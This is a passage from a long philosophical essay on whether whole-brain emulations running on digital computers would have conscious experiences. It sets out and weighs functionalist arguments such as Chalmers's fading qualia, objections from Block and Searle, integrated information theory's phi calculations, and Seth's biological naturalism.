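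The usual argument for functionalism starts from multiple realisability. Humans feel pain, and octopuses plausibly do too, despite having very different nervous systems. Schwitzgebel adds imaginary aliens who cry out when injured, seek medical help and swear revenge, but whose thinking runs on hydraulics. It would be odd to deny them pain merely because they have no neurons. He also makes a "Copernican" argument that, with about a trillion galaxies in the observable universe, we would be suspiciously lucky if experience had arisen only in creatures with our exact biology.

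All this supports some flexibility about materials, but it doesn't show that silicon would be enough, since an octopus still has neurons. Schwitzgebel himself allows that evolution may always converge on biologies sharing some crucial feature that chips lack. To extend the conclusion to chips, a functionalist needs an argument that starts from a human brain and changes only the material.

### Fading qualia

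Chalmers (1995) offers two arguments of this kind in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He defends a principle of organisational invariance: if a system has experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences.

A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the earlier states and the inputs. The description is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that describing a brain at the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough. To have the same experiences, two systems with the same organisation must also be in matching states at the time, since a person who is asleep does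 not share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

Now imagine replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip takes in the electrical and chemical signals its neuron would have received, and gives out what the neuron would have given out. Once two neighbouring neurons are both chips, they can communicate digitally. At the end, no neurons remain. In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

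1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person has no experiences at all.
2. A series of tiny replacements leads from the person to the duplicate, and every system in the series has the same functional organisation.
3. Along the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
4. It does not vanish at a single step.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but badly mistaken about its own experiences.
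6. Conscious, rational beings are not mistaken in that way.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false, and the duplicate has experiences.

Step 2 guarantees that the person's behaviour never changes along the way. Step 4 rules out a single neuron switching off a whole field of experience. If one could, swapping that neuron in and out would turn the person's experience on and off. Chalmers regards this as a brute discontinuity unlike anything in the known laws of nature.

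Steps 5 and 6 concern a halfway case whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, the original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms, but Joe sees only a tepid pink. The roar of the crowd is a distant rumble to him, and a throbbing headache is a mild twinge. Yet Joe exclaims about the vivid colours and may complain about the noise. Real people sometimes make similar mistakes, such as patients with blindness denial, who insist that they can see. But Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's.

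The philosopher John Searle had imagined the middle of the series differently. In his version, you notice that your sight is going and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the half-silicon brain could support this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did in the original person, where they supported thoughts about basketball. Step 2 therefore has to require the same inner organisation, not just the same behaviour. If the chips preserved only what the person says and does, other processes in the head could amount to horror, and Searle's story might be true.

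### Dancing qualia

Even if the first argument works, the duplicate might have different experiences from the original, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. The first argument doesn't rule this out, because the systems in between could see intermediate colours without being badly wrong about anything. Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, similarly expects a brain simulation to have experiences, but with a different "texture", rather as a digital copy of a film differs from the 35mm original.

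The second argument is aimed at such views:

1. Suppose that a person sees red where the silicon duplicate sees blue.
2. Replace a tenth of the brain at a time. At least one of these steps must change the experience noticeably.
3. Take the systems just before and just after that step. Build the silicon circuit that the second has and the first lacks, and install it in the first as a backup, with a switch that passes control between the neural circuit and the silicon one.
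4. Flipping the switch changes the experience, say from red to blue.
5. Flipping the switch leaves the functional organisation as it was, so the person notices nothing.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice so large a change.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 works because red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. Each replacement also has to be fairly small, because if the switch replaced half the brain, one might say that it created a new person, who would not notice a change.

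Özkural proposes that an upload would not notice the new texture of its experience because its memories would replay in that texture too. This is easier to believe when the whole brain changes at once than when a switch swaps one small circuit. It might still hold in the second case if remembering a colour uses the same circuit as seeing it.

Chalmers admits that his argument cannot exclude a tiny shift in experience, such as from one dark red to a slightly darker one, or a change at the unattended edge of vision. It also does not directly cover duplicates that run much faster or slower than the original, because a circuit from one would not work when plugged into the other. This matters for emulation because the fly program runs far more slowly than a fly's brain. He replies that we could run the experiment on a slowed-down version of the brain, and that it would be arbitrary if speed changed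 the quality of experience when nothing else could.

In 1995, Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was much stronger than the fading qualia argument. He now prefers the fading qualia argument, according to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

### What the conclusion covers

Both arguments are about duplicates, and a system can behave like a person without being a duplicate of one. Schwitzgebel calculates that a rulebook listing a reply to every possible five minutes of Chinese text would need about 10<sup>1000</sup> pages. The book might reply suitably in a short conversation, but looking up a page is nothing like the interaction of billions of neurons, so the replacement arguments give no reason to think the book has experiences. The same is true of the digital sphinx, however realistically it walks. The fly program is not a duplicate either, because without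 hunger or learning it lacks many of a fly's dispositions.

Chalmers claims only that his principle of invariance is a law of nature, comparable to the law of gravity. He grants that one can coherently imagine a duplicate without experiences, and that experience may be something more than functional organisation. His claim is weaker than the view that pain simply is a functional state, but it is enough to settle whether an emulation would feel pain.

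The principle less clearly covers a program on an ordinary computer. A brain in which each neuron has become a chip still has billions of separate parts acting on one another, while a processor may work through its simulated neurons a few at a time. Chalmers addresses this difference by extending the series. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, then having fewer and fewer people do the same tasks, using written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. He accepts that the resulting system would have experiences, though that person would not share them. A processor that updates simulated neurons from memory is in much the same position as the person. Whether the records preserve the original causal organisation is a further question, and critics of simulation think they do not.

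### Objections to the replacement arguments

The most direct attack is on the premise that Joe could not be so wrong about himself. Chalmers says that Joe has no "functional pathology", because he has the same functional organisation as a healthy person. As Mogensen reports, Block replied in 2023 that this begs the question. If Joe's introspection is wildly inaccurate, it is malfunctioning, and Chalmers can rule out a malfunction only by assuming that healthy introspection depends on functional organisation alone.

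Block seems right about that. Without the word "pathology", Chalmers can still appeal to the empirical generalisation that rational people are roughly right about their own vivid experiences. But everyone whose introspection has supported that generalisation had a brain made of neurons, so the evidence does not cover a case like Joe's. Mogensen concedes Block's point but still finds Joe's situation bizarre, and would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument.

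Functionalists can reply that the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. Chalmers argues that if a change of material could alter experience without our noticing, our own qualia might be changing, or "dancing", right now. An opponent can answer that a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron and a chip is not, but then has to explain why experience should depend on that difference.

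Schwitzgebel objects to a simpler version of the argument, which relies on the patient's own reports. The chips guarantee that the patient will keep claiming to be conscious whether or not any experience remains, so the claims are worthless as evidence. The objection does not refute the numbered arguments, which depend on how strange the mismatch between experience and judgement would be, but it does count against a remark Chalmers makes about actually carrying out the switching experiment. He predicts that he would report a constant red and become even more convinced of his principle, but he would say so even if the principle were false.

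Other critics deny that the replacement parts could exist. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that a neuron's signals depend on so much of its chemistry and fine structure that, in Schwitzgebel's summary, probably only another biological neuron could do the same job. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have similar doubts. Chalmers replies that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then there are no silicon duplicates, and a principle about duplicates remains true. That is correct, but the principle would then not apply to any computer, so it would give no support to people who hope to be uploaded.

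Functionalists have a better reply for emulation. A chip in a living head has to absorb and release real chemicals in the space of a single cell, whereas a simulated neuron only exchanges numbers with other simulated neurons, and programmers can simulate the chemicals too. So an emulation might be possible even if the implant is not. But the fading argument needs a series of intermediate cases between the brain and the machine, and without the implant there is no such series. Chalmers would say that it is arbitrary for the principle to hold only between systems that gradual replacement can connect.

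Mogensen tries to answer the argument without supposing that Joe is wrong about anything. In his analogy, someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, speck by speck. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is clearly not a bronze of anyone else. If an experience is similarly a brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue, then replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. In the middle, it would be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but certain that he has no other. He would never see tepid pink, so no conscious person would be mistaken about what he sees.

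This response requires borderline cases of experience, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually from single cells to humans, so it is also hard to believe in a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures.

The escape also requires experience to be holistic. If we replaced all the visual neurons first, we would expect Joe to go blind but keep hearing the crowd. He would then be conscious but fail to notice his own blindness. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the remaining neural activity produces experience only as part of the whole pattern, not by itself. Someone who already thinks that experience is a kind of brain activity can accept both conditions fairly easily, so the fading argument is unlikely to persuade its main opponents.

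### The nation of China and the water pipes

Critics of functionalism also describe systems that have the right organisation yet seem obviously mindless. Block imagines a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its hollow head. Lights show them the signals from the sense organs, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man has one small task, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to M if it reads G and light 17 comes on. Together they carry out the machine table that describes your functional organisation. In a second version, the billion people of 1970s China do the same work by two-way radio for an hour, reading the current state from satellites.

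If a mental state is just a state in such a table, the nation and its artificial body feel whatever you would feel. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be such a system, so he doubts the theory too. He calls this the absent qualia argument.

One can object that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look as if it could have experiences either. Block replies that we know from our own case that brains can have them, but have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the best explanation of the system's screams and winces is that its designers built it to mimic us. Chalmers argues instead that we should not trust our intuition about nations, since it would also have ruled out brains.

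*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses a different reply, from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. They calculated that the table for a human mind would need at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> little men. Nobody can picture that many, let alone have reliable intuitions about them.

The number is so large because each man handles one square of a table for the entire mind. An emulation instead has a component for each neuron. Replacing each neuron with a person would take 86 billion people, about ten times the number alive, and the system would share the brain's internal layout as well as its inputs and outputs. So the original example is a weaker objection to the claim that emulations could have experiences than to a functionalism based only on the overall table.

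Block himself thinks that this sort of difference affects our intuitions. He describes tiny aliens who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. In his example, you live for years among matter made of these ships, until they make up most of your body. He thinks you would still feel pain, because your synapses would work by the same electrochemical mechanisms as before. An emulation falls between this case and the little men, because it keeps the pattern of the brain's activity but has none of the electrochemistry.

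*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses an example much closer to emulation. Searle first imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for arranging Chinese characters. People outside take his output for a Chinese speaker's answers, but he understands no Chinese. Some researchers at Berkeley and MIT replied that a program simulating the actual firing of neurons at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain would surely understand.

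Searle answers by imagining that the man in the room operates a set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in the simulated brain. When Chinese characters come in, he looks up which valves to open and close, and the right answer comes out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To the suggestion that they understand it together, he replies that the man could in principle memorise the whole network and work the valves in his imagination, still without understanding Chinese. In Searle's view, the program is "simulating the wrong things about the brain" because it copies the formal structure of the neurons' firing but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce a mind.

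The paper is about understanding, not experience, though Schwitzgebel notes that in later work Searle clearly meant the argument to cover consciousness too. Searle allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and calls this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

Functionalists can reply that the man only moves the parts, so his ignorance of Chinese is no more evidence about the whole system than a single neuron's ignorance is about a brain. The example also makes it easy to overlook how large the system would have to be. If each neuron in a human brain fired just once, and the man turned one valve a second for each firing, he would need about 2,700 years. It is hard to judge a system like that, and picturing a man turning valves doesn't make it easier.

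Chalmers and Searle still disagree about causes. The pipes push water through one another in a pattern that matches the brain's. Chalmers thinks only this pattern matters, and he explicitly accepts that a system of water pipes could be conscious. Searle thinks a brain produces a mind through specific powers that its materials have and water pipes lack. But he does not say which powers these are, so it is hard to test his claim or to tell whether a computer could have them.

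### Mandelbaum on copying the connectome

Functionalists still have to say which organisation a copy must reproduce. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) concludes that we should be sceptical that copying a person's connectome would be enough to recreate their mind, including their experiences.

His main evidence is neuromodulation. Chemicals such as serotonin, dopamine and the neuropeptides change how neurons respond to their inputs, and can switch a whole circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, they can affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. The same connectome is therefore compatible with very different experiences.

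Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is a biological theory, on which experience depends on the specific neural machinery we have, including how its electrical and chemical signals interact. The other is "subneural" functionalism, on which experience still depends on organisation, but of parts smaller than neurons, perhaps far smaller. He claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live options, not that it is true. If it is true, even a very detailed emulation might have no experiences.

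He also reports one of Block's arguments for the biological theory. In a classic experiment, people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out a row, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they experience all twelve letters but have access to only a few, which would refute any theory that equates experience with being available for report. Even if Block is right, the result does not show that biology matters. People might experience the other letters because of how activity is organised within the visual system, and a good emulation would copy that organisation too.

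Mandelbaum's choice is less awkward for functionalists than it sounds, because functionalism doesn't require the components to be neurons. Chalmers allows that if glial cells, the brain's support cells, play a significant role, they are part of the organisation and a duplicate has to include them. He could treat dopamine the same way. Drugs that alter experience usually alter what people are disposed to do, so a wiring diagram without the chemistry isn't fine-grained enough for his principle. Adding the concentrations of chemicals like dopamine would take an emulation to level 6 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale.

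Mandelbaum says the appeal of whole-brain emulation was that one could copy a brain without fully understanding it. Each finer level of detail adds more to measure and understand, which makes emulation harder in practice. He warns that copying every molecule would be unworkable, but his examples show only that chemical signals matter, not that every molecule does. The examples are enough to disqualify the fly program, which leaves out neuromodulation.

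He adds that an upload without experiences might be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs either. It would be a "giant calculator" that nobody knew how to motivate. Such an upload would also fail to duplicate the original person, who did act, so functionalists would not expect it to share that person's experiences.

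## The view that the hardware's own causal structure decides

According to integrated information theory (IIT), even a perfect emulation of a brain would not share the brain's experiences if it ran on an ordinary computer. The theory holds that experience depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, whether or not those parts are living cells. In a computer the parts are transistors, and they interact in much the same way whether the machine is simulating a brain or calculating a payroll. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since.

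### From experience to phi

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties that they believe every conceivable experience has. They turn each into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience.

| Every experience is | So the physical system must |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic: it exists for whoever has it | Have effects on itself, not just on other things |
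| Specific: it is this experience and no other | Pick out, by its present state, one particular cause and effect |
| Unified: it does not divide into separate experiences | Lose some of this power however one divides it |
| Definite: it contains certain things and no more | Have a definite border and definite units |
| Structured: it has parts that relate to one another | Contain smaller groups of units whose causes and effects overlap |

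Albantakis and colleagues call this translation an "inference to a good explanation", and a critic can dispute it. A functionalist, for example, may agree that experiences are unified but explain the unity by how the brain combines information to guide speech and action.

The theory's central notion is cause-effect power, a system's capacity to affect and be affected by itself. To measure it, one would put the system into each of its possible states and record how likely each next state is. Only the resulting table of probabilities matters to the theory, so it makes no difference whether the units are neurons or logic gates. Because the table includes what would happen in states the system is not in, a silent neuron that could fire still contributes to experience, while a disabled one does not.

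Integration is the part that causes trouble for computers. To measure it, the theory divides the system into parts, replaces the signals between them with random noise, and asks how much worse the system's present state now determines its next one:

*φ* = *p* · log<sub>2</sub>(*p* / *p*<sub>cut</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability of the next state that the intact system most strongly specifies, and *p*<sub>cut</sub> is the probability of that same state after the cut. A similar calculation runs backwards, from the present state to its cause, and the smaller of the two results is the loss from the cut. The system's integrated information, *φ<sub>s</sub>* ("small phi"), is the loss at its weakest point, which is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could break.

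Many overlapping groups of units in a brain or a computer may have some integrated information. According to the theory, the group with the most, called a complex, has an experience, and the groups that overlap with it have no experience of their own. Φ ("big phi") measures how much experience a complex has. It is the sum of the causes and effects of all the smaller groups inside the complex, together with their overlaps. The pattern of these causes and effects determines what the experience is like.

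### Two networks with the same output

Systems with the same output can have different values of phi. For example, suppose two units, A and B, copy each other at every step. If A starts with the value *a* and B with *b*, A will show *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on.

A second network has ten units in a row, and each copies the one before it. If the row is loaded with alternating copies of *a* and *b*, the last unit will show the same sequence for ten steps. Someone who saw only these outputs could not tell the two networks apart.

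In the loop, each state leads to exactly one next state, so *p* = 1. If we cut both wires and feed each unit a coin flip instead, the chance that both end up in the right state is 1/4. The loss is log<sub>2</sub>(1 / 0.25) = 2. The backward calculation gives the same answer, because each state has only one possible predecessor. Cutting one wire gives a loss of 1, but the loss per connection cut is the same, and the theory breaks ties by using the larger total loss. So the loop has *φ<sub>s</sub>* = 2.

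In the row, signals travel only forwards, so no connections lead from later units back to earlier ones. A cut that removes only backward connections therefore changes nothing, so *φ<sub>s</sub>* = 0 for the row and for every group of units inside it. According to IIT, the loop has a tiny amount of experience and the row has none.

Feedback alone does not produce much experience either. Albantakis and colleagues calculated Φ for several six-unit networks. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbour forms a single complex, but its Φ is only 7.65. A lattice with varied, overlapping connections has a Φ of 6,747. Three weakly linked pairs split into three separate complexes. The researchers compare this last network to the cerebellum, which has several times more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience.

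IIT's proponents also cite a clinical test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its electrical response. The test reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a successful prediction. The result supports the idea that experience requires brain activity that is both varied and integrated. But the test does not measure phi, and a functionalist can accept the result, because a brain that loses this kind of activity also stops doing most of what it does when awake.

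### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch considered a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They argued that the simulated brain would be merely virtual and that simulating it would not produce experience, just as simulating a giant star would not bend space around the computer. They suspected that the computer itself, though real, would break down into many small complexes of low phi.

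Ten years later, their group tested this suspicion on a computer small enough to analyse. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared a network of four simple on-off units, P, Q, R and S, with a computer that simulates it. The computer has 117 units and, like an ordinary one, stores its program in memory. It works as follows:

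1. Four registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
2. The program stores the rule that gives the network's next state for each present state.
3. A selector circuit uses the present state to look up the next one.
4. The new state waits in a buffer until a clock lets it into the registers.

The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original. Apart from that delay, the two go through the same sequence of states forever.

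The four-unit network forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size, while the computer as a whole has *φ<sub>s</sub>* = 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. *φ<sub>s</sub>* is zero if even one part of a system affects the rest without being affected by it, or is affected by the rest without affecting it, so a larger machine can easily score lower than a smaller one.

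The team then had the computer simulate a different four-unit network, one that follows Rule 110. This network's causal structure differs greatly from the first one's, but the computer's own causal structure hardly changes. So if IIT is right, any experience in the computer has nothing to do with what it simulates. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), by Tononi and co-authors, describes the computer as an aggregate of "dust". The theory does imply, though, that some of this dust has a trace of experience of its own.

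Findlay and colleagues extend the argument from four units to a human brain. They argue that the same kind of computer could be enlarged until it can simulate any system, and that it would still be fragmented. They conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

The caution is sensible. A system of 117 on-off units has about 10<sup>35</sup> possible states, and the calculation was feasible only because the computer's signals pass through a few bottlenecks, which allow shortcuts. Nobody can repeat the exact calculation for a commercial processor with billions of transistors, let alone a supercomputer with many processors exchanging data. These larger machines would plausibly fragment too, since each transistor interacts directly with very few others, but this is an extrapolation from a very small machine.

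Another objection is that the team looked for the complex at the wrong scale. Neurons consist of molecules, but IIT allows a neuron to be a single unit if phi is highest at that scale. Perhaps we should likewise treat all the circuitry behind one simulated neuron as a single unit that updates once per simulated step. These units would then influence one another just as the neurons do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers has publicly asked why ordinary computers could not be conscious according to IIT, and this possibility makes his question a fair one.

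IIT requires a large unit to be integrated in its own right, more so than any smaller group of parts inside it. Otherwise the theory would "make something out of nothing". In an ordinary computer, the same processor updates one simulated neuron after another, so it is hard to divide the hardware into one integrated unit per neuron. Marshall and colleagues report that the 117-unit computer also fails to match the original network at larger scales, partly because its integrated units do not correspond to the simulated ones and partly because of the bottlenecks. This position is consistent, but it makes whether any emulation has experiences depend on a technical rule about units that nobody has tested separately.

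### Brain-like hardware

On this view, silicon hardware could still have experiences. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, say that an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical parts affected one another very much as a natural brain's do. The obvious candidates are neuromorphic chips, which copy some of the brain's layout in hardware. A chip with a physical circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse would have the brain's feedback loops, without a central processor that everything has to pass through.

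So the choice of machine could matter more than the choice of program. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues could produce the same spikes on a laptop and on a chip of this kind, but under IIT the chip might contain a large complex and the laptop only fragments.

Marshall and colleagues propose to study this by having a neuromorphic system simulate a small network, as the 117-unit computer did. They expect the hardware to have either little integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to the network it simulates, or a rich structure that matches the network's. They have not yet done the calculation, which is harder than for an ordinary computer because the neuromorphic system has no bottlenecks that allow shortcuts.

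Calling a computer "neuromorphic" does not show that it has the causal structure this view requires, either. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic supercomputer that has simulated a piece of cortex with 80,000 neurons, consists of many ordinary processor cores, each of which simulates a batch of neurons in software. Each core therefore seems to have the same problem as any other computer.

IIT is indifferent to what a system's parts are made of, but it denies that equivalent information processing is enough for the same experiences. Its openness to silicon is easily mistaken for support for emulation in general. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, suggests that an accurate insect emulation may well be conscious, and says IIT lends credence to the idea that systems with equivalent information processing have the same experiences. That is almost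 the reverse of the theory's position, and Tononi and Koch had rejected the idea for brain simulations four years earlier.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that a theory like IIT has to be either false or unscientific. Their "unfolding argument" starts from the fact that one can replace a network containing feedback with one that has none, as the row of ten units replaced the loop. The argument runs roughly as follows:

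1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. The two networks would therefore give exactly the same reports in every experiment.
4. Looking inside them does not help, because which internal features matter for experience is the very thing in dispute.
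5. So if a theory accepts that the network without feedback could be conscious, it is wrong to require feedback. If it denies this, no experiment could support the denial.

Proponents of IIT accept the second step. Albantakis and Tononi cite a computer science theorem to show that a system without feedback can generally carry out any computation, though not always practically. The row needed one unit for every step of its output, and reproducing a brain's behaviour over a lifetime would require an impractically large network.

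Defenders of this view reject the assumption that all reports are equally good evidence. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that healthy adults know from their own case that their reports of experience are accurate, but nothing comparable validates the reports of the network that replaces them. On this approach, scientists should develop the theory on humans, who are known to have experience, and then apply it to machines. The replacement's reports don't count against the theory, because they were never evidence of experience.

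This is a reasonable reply to the charge that IIT is false, but it is less convincing against the charge that IIT is untestable. People who fall into dreamless sleep have less integrated brains, but they also stop perceiving, planning and answering questions. Human experiments of this kind change the causal structure and the function together, so they cannot show which one experience depends on. Emulation would separate the two, but we have no evidence from such cases.

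This gives functionalists only limited support, because no report could show that the network without feedback is conscious either. The argument also threatens views other than IIT. Chalmers's principle covers only systems with the same fine-grained inner organisation as a conscious one, so it doesn't cover the unfolded network. But if a theory may not distinguish between systems that give the same outputs, then Chalmers may not distinguish between a brain and a giant rulebook that gives the same replies.

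### Shanahan's Twin Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) adapts the thought experiment of gradually replacing neurons to challenge IIT. In his version, tiny robots take over each neuron's inputs and outputs and send the signals to an external computer, which simulates the neuron. When two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the physical connection between them disappears. Software replaces the brain's feedback loops one by one, while the person's behavior stays the same.

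The patient is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. Afterward, "Twin Tononi" still lectures on IIT and still insists he is certain that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan indicating that all the neurons in his head are inactive. He can distrust the scan, give up his claim to be conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection. The real Tononi would then have to say that his twin is sincerely and completely wrong about having experiences.

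On Shanahan's reading of IIT, experience fades during the procedure, but it might also disappear in jumps. The complex is the group of units with the highest *φ<sub>s</sub>*, so a small change can suddenly alter its borders. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, slightly modifying a lattice shrinks the main complex from six units to four. IIT's proponents therefore have a principled reason to reject Chalmers's premise that no single replacement could switch off a large part of someone's experience, though they must still accept that the patient wouldn't notice such a change.

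Shanahan then imagines a switch that moves Tononi back and forth between neurons and simulation. Someone tortures Twin Tononi and then restores the original brain, with memories of the torture. A defender of IIT has to say that nobody suffered at the time and that the memories are false. Next, someone offers Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memories erased before he returns to his neurons. Shanahan argues that if Tononi believed his theory, he would expect to earn the money without suffering, yet nobody would accept the offer.

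The refusal proves less than Shanahan suggests. Someone who is 95 percent confident in IIT still sees a one in twenty chance of being tortured, and $10,000 is poor compensation for that. We would expect anyone with reasonable doubts about a theory of consciousness to turn down the offer.

His argument about self-knowledge is stronger. Tononi says he is certain that he is conscious, and IIT attributes his consciousness to his brain's high phi. But he has never measured his phi. A chain of causes in his brain leads him to make the claim, and an equivalent chain in the computer leads his twin to make it too. Phi is not a step in either chain, so it is hard to see why Tononi is entitled to his certainty and his twin is not.

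IIT's defenders can answer that phi is not an extra step because it belongs to the whole causal structure. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi and his co-authors argue that only a complex truly exists as a single thing, so only a complex truly causes anything. On that view, Tononi's experience causes his claim, while the computer contains only switching transistors and no one who could make a claim.

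This gives the two claims different causes, but it depends on accepting IIT's unusual account of what exists. It also changes nothing about how either system behaves. In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) point out that IIT's mathematics calculates an experience from a physical description of a system without altering what the system does next. They consider this a flaw and suggest that the mathematics may need revision.

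### Chips that leave no room for experience

Kleiner and Ludwig have their own argument against experience in computers, which does not depend on IIT. It starts from the way manufacturers make chips. Engineers test a design before production and the finished chip afterwards, to ensure that it does exactly what its specification says. They eliminate or suppress anything that would make it do something else, such as electrons leaking through a transistor's insulation. The argument is about AI systems, but it applies equally to brain emulations on the same chips:

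1. Testing ensures that nothing changes a chip's computations from those in its specification.
2. If experience affects how conscious systems behave over time, and a program on such a chip has experiences, then something does change the computations.
3. So if experience affects how conscious systems behave over time, no program on such a chip has experiences.

They call the condition in steps 2 and 3 "dynamical relevance". In their analogy, a heavy box in a car's boot is relevant to a theory of how the car moves because it changes the car's path, while the colour of the seats is not. More exactly, let *k<sub>T</sub>* be the course of events that a scientific theory *T* predicts without mentioning experience, and *k<sub>M</sub>* the course that the true theory of consciousness predicts, described in *T*'s terms. Experience is dynamically relevant if, for some such theory *T*, *k<sub>M</sub>*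 ≠ *k<sub>T</sub>* whenever a system is conscious.

This is the argument's weakest premise, and Kleiner and Ludwig do not claim to have established it. They support it with the example of an ordinary experiment in which a volunteer presses a button after consciously seeing an image. If experience had no effect on the button press, we could learn nothing about experience from the experiment, and the whole science of consciousness might make no sense.

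But experience can make that kind of difference without being dynamically relevant in Kleiner and Ludwig's sense. If seeing the image is a certain process in the brain, then the seeing causes the button press, and neuroscience already includes that cause in its predictions as a brain process. Experience is dynamically relevant only if those predictions are wrong. Kleiner and Ludwig also prove that if experience is relevant at one level of description, it is relevant at every lower level, and they suggest treating quantum theory as the lowest. Their premise therefore implies that matter in a conscious brain departs from what quantum theory predicts when it leaves experience out. This is a much stronger claim than we need to explain the button experiment, and there is no good evidence for it.

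The proof also assumes that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computations, not on the physics beneath them. IIT's supporters would reject this assumption. Without it, experience might slightly alter the currents in a chip without ever flipping a bit, and the tests would not rule that out.

If the premise is true and people's reports depend on experience in the way Kleiner and Ludwig have in mind, the departures from existing theory must be large enough to change what people say and do. An emulation that follows existing neuroscience would then get the original's behaviour wrong, however detailed it was, and researchers could in principle measure the error.

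## The view that only living systems have experiences

Every creature known to have experiences is alive, and biological naturalists think that only living things can have them. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) makes the most developed case for this view. On Seth's version, not all living systems have experiences, so a yeast cell may feel nothing. He allows that something not made of carbon might count as alive in the relevant sense, but holds that an ordinary computer does not, whatever program it runs. Seth is mainly concerned with AI, but his view also implies that a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would not have experiences.

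### What a brain does and what it is

Computer engineers keep hardware and software separate so that the same program gives the same results on different machines. Seth sees no such division in the brain. Electrical activity reshapes the synapses that carry it, chemicals drift between cells and alter that activity, and every neuron constantly repairs itself. Evolution added these processes piecemeal, and each came to depend on others. Seth concludes that one probably cannot separate what a brain does from what it is.

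He also argues that the standard notion of computation leaves a lot out. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, applies a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols, one step at a time. Only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take. The fly program would carry out the same computation even if it took a century to simulate one second. Voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, and a digital computer can only approximate them. Some biological functions also involve particular materials by definition, as digestion involves food.

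Seth accepts that these points leave room for alternatives to computational functionalism but do not refute it. A program can track a voltage with an error smaller than the brain's noise. It can also keep a simulated clock, so that a signal arriving two simulated milliseconds late has the effect it would have in the animal. Experience seems to unfold in time, and so do the states of an emulation, though more slowly.

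### Experience as the regulation of a living body

Seth's positive argument starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its predictions. On this theory, our perceptions are the brain's best guesses about what is causing the signals. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body, such as its temperature or blood pressure. Their main purpose is to keep the body within safe limits, so the predicted value works as a target. If the body is colder than predicted, the brain can remove the error by making the body shiver.

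Seth thinks this explains why visual experience differs from emotion. Vision presents objects in space because visual predictions serve to find out what is there, whereas emotions feel good or bad because they come from predictions that serve to keep us alive.

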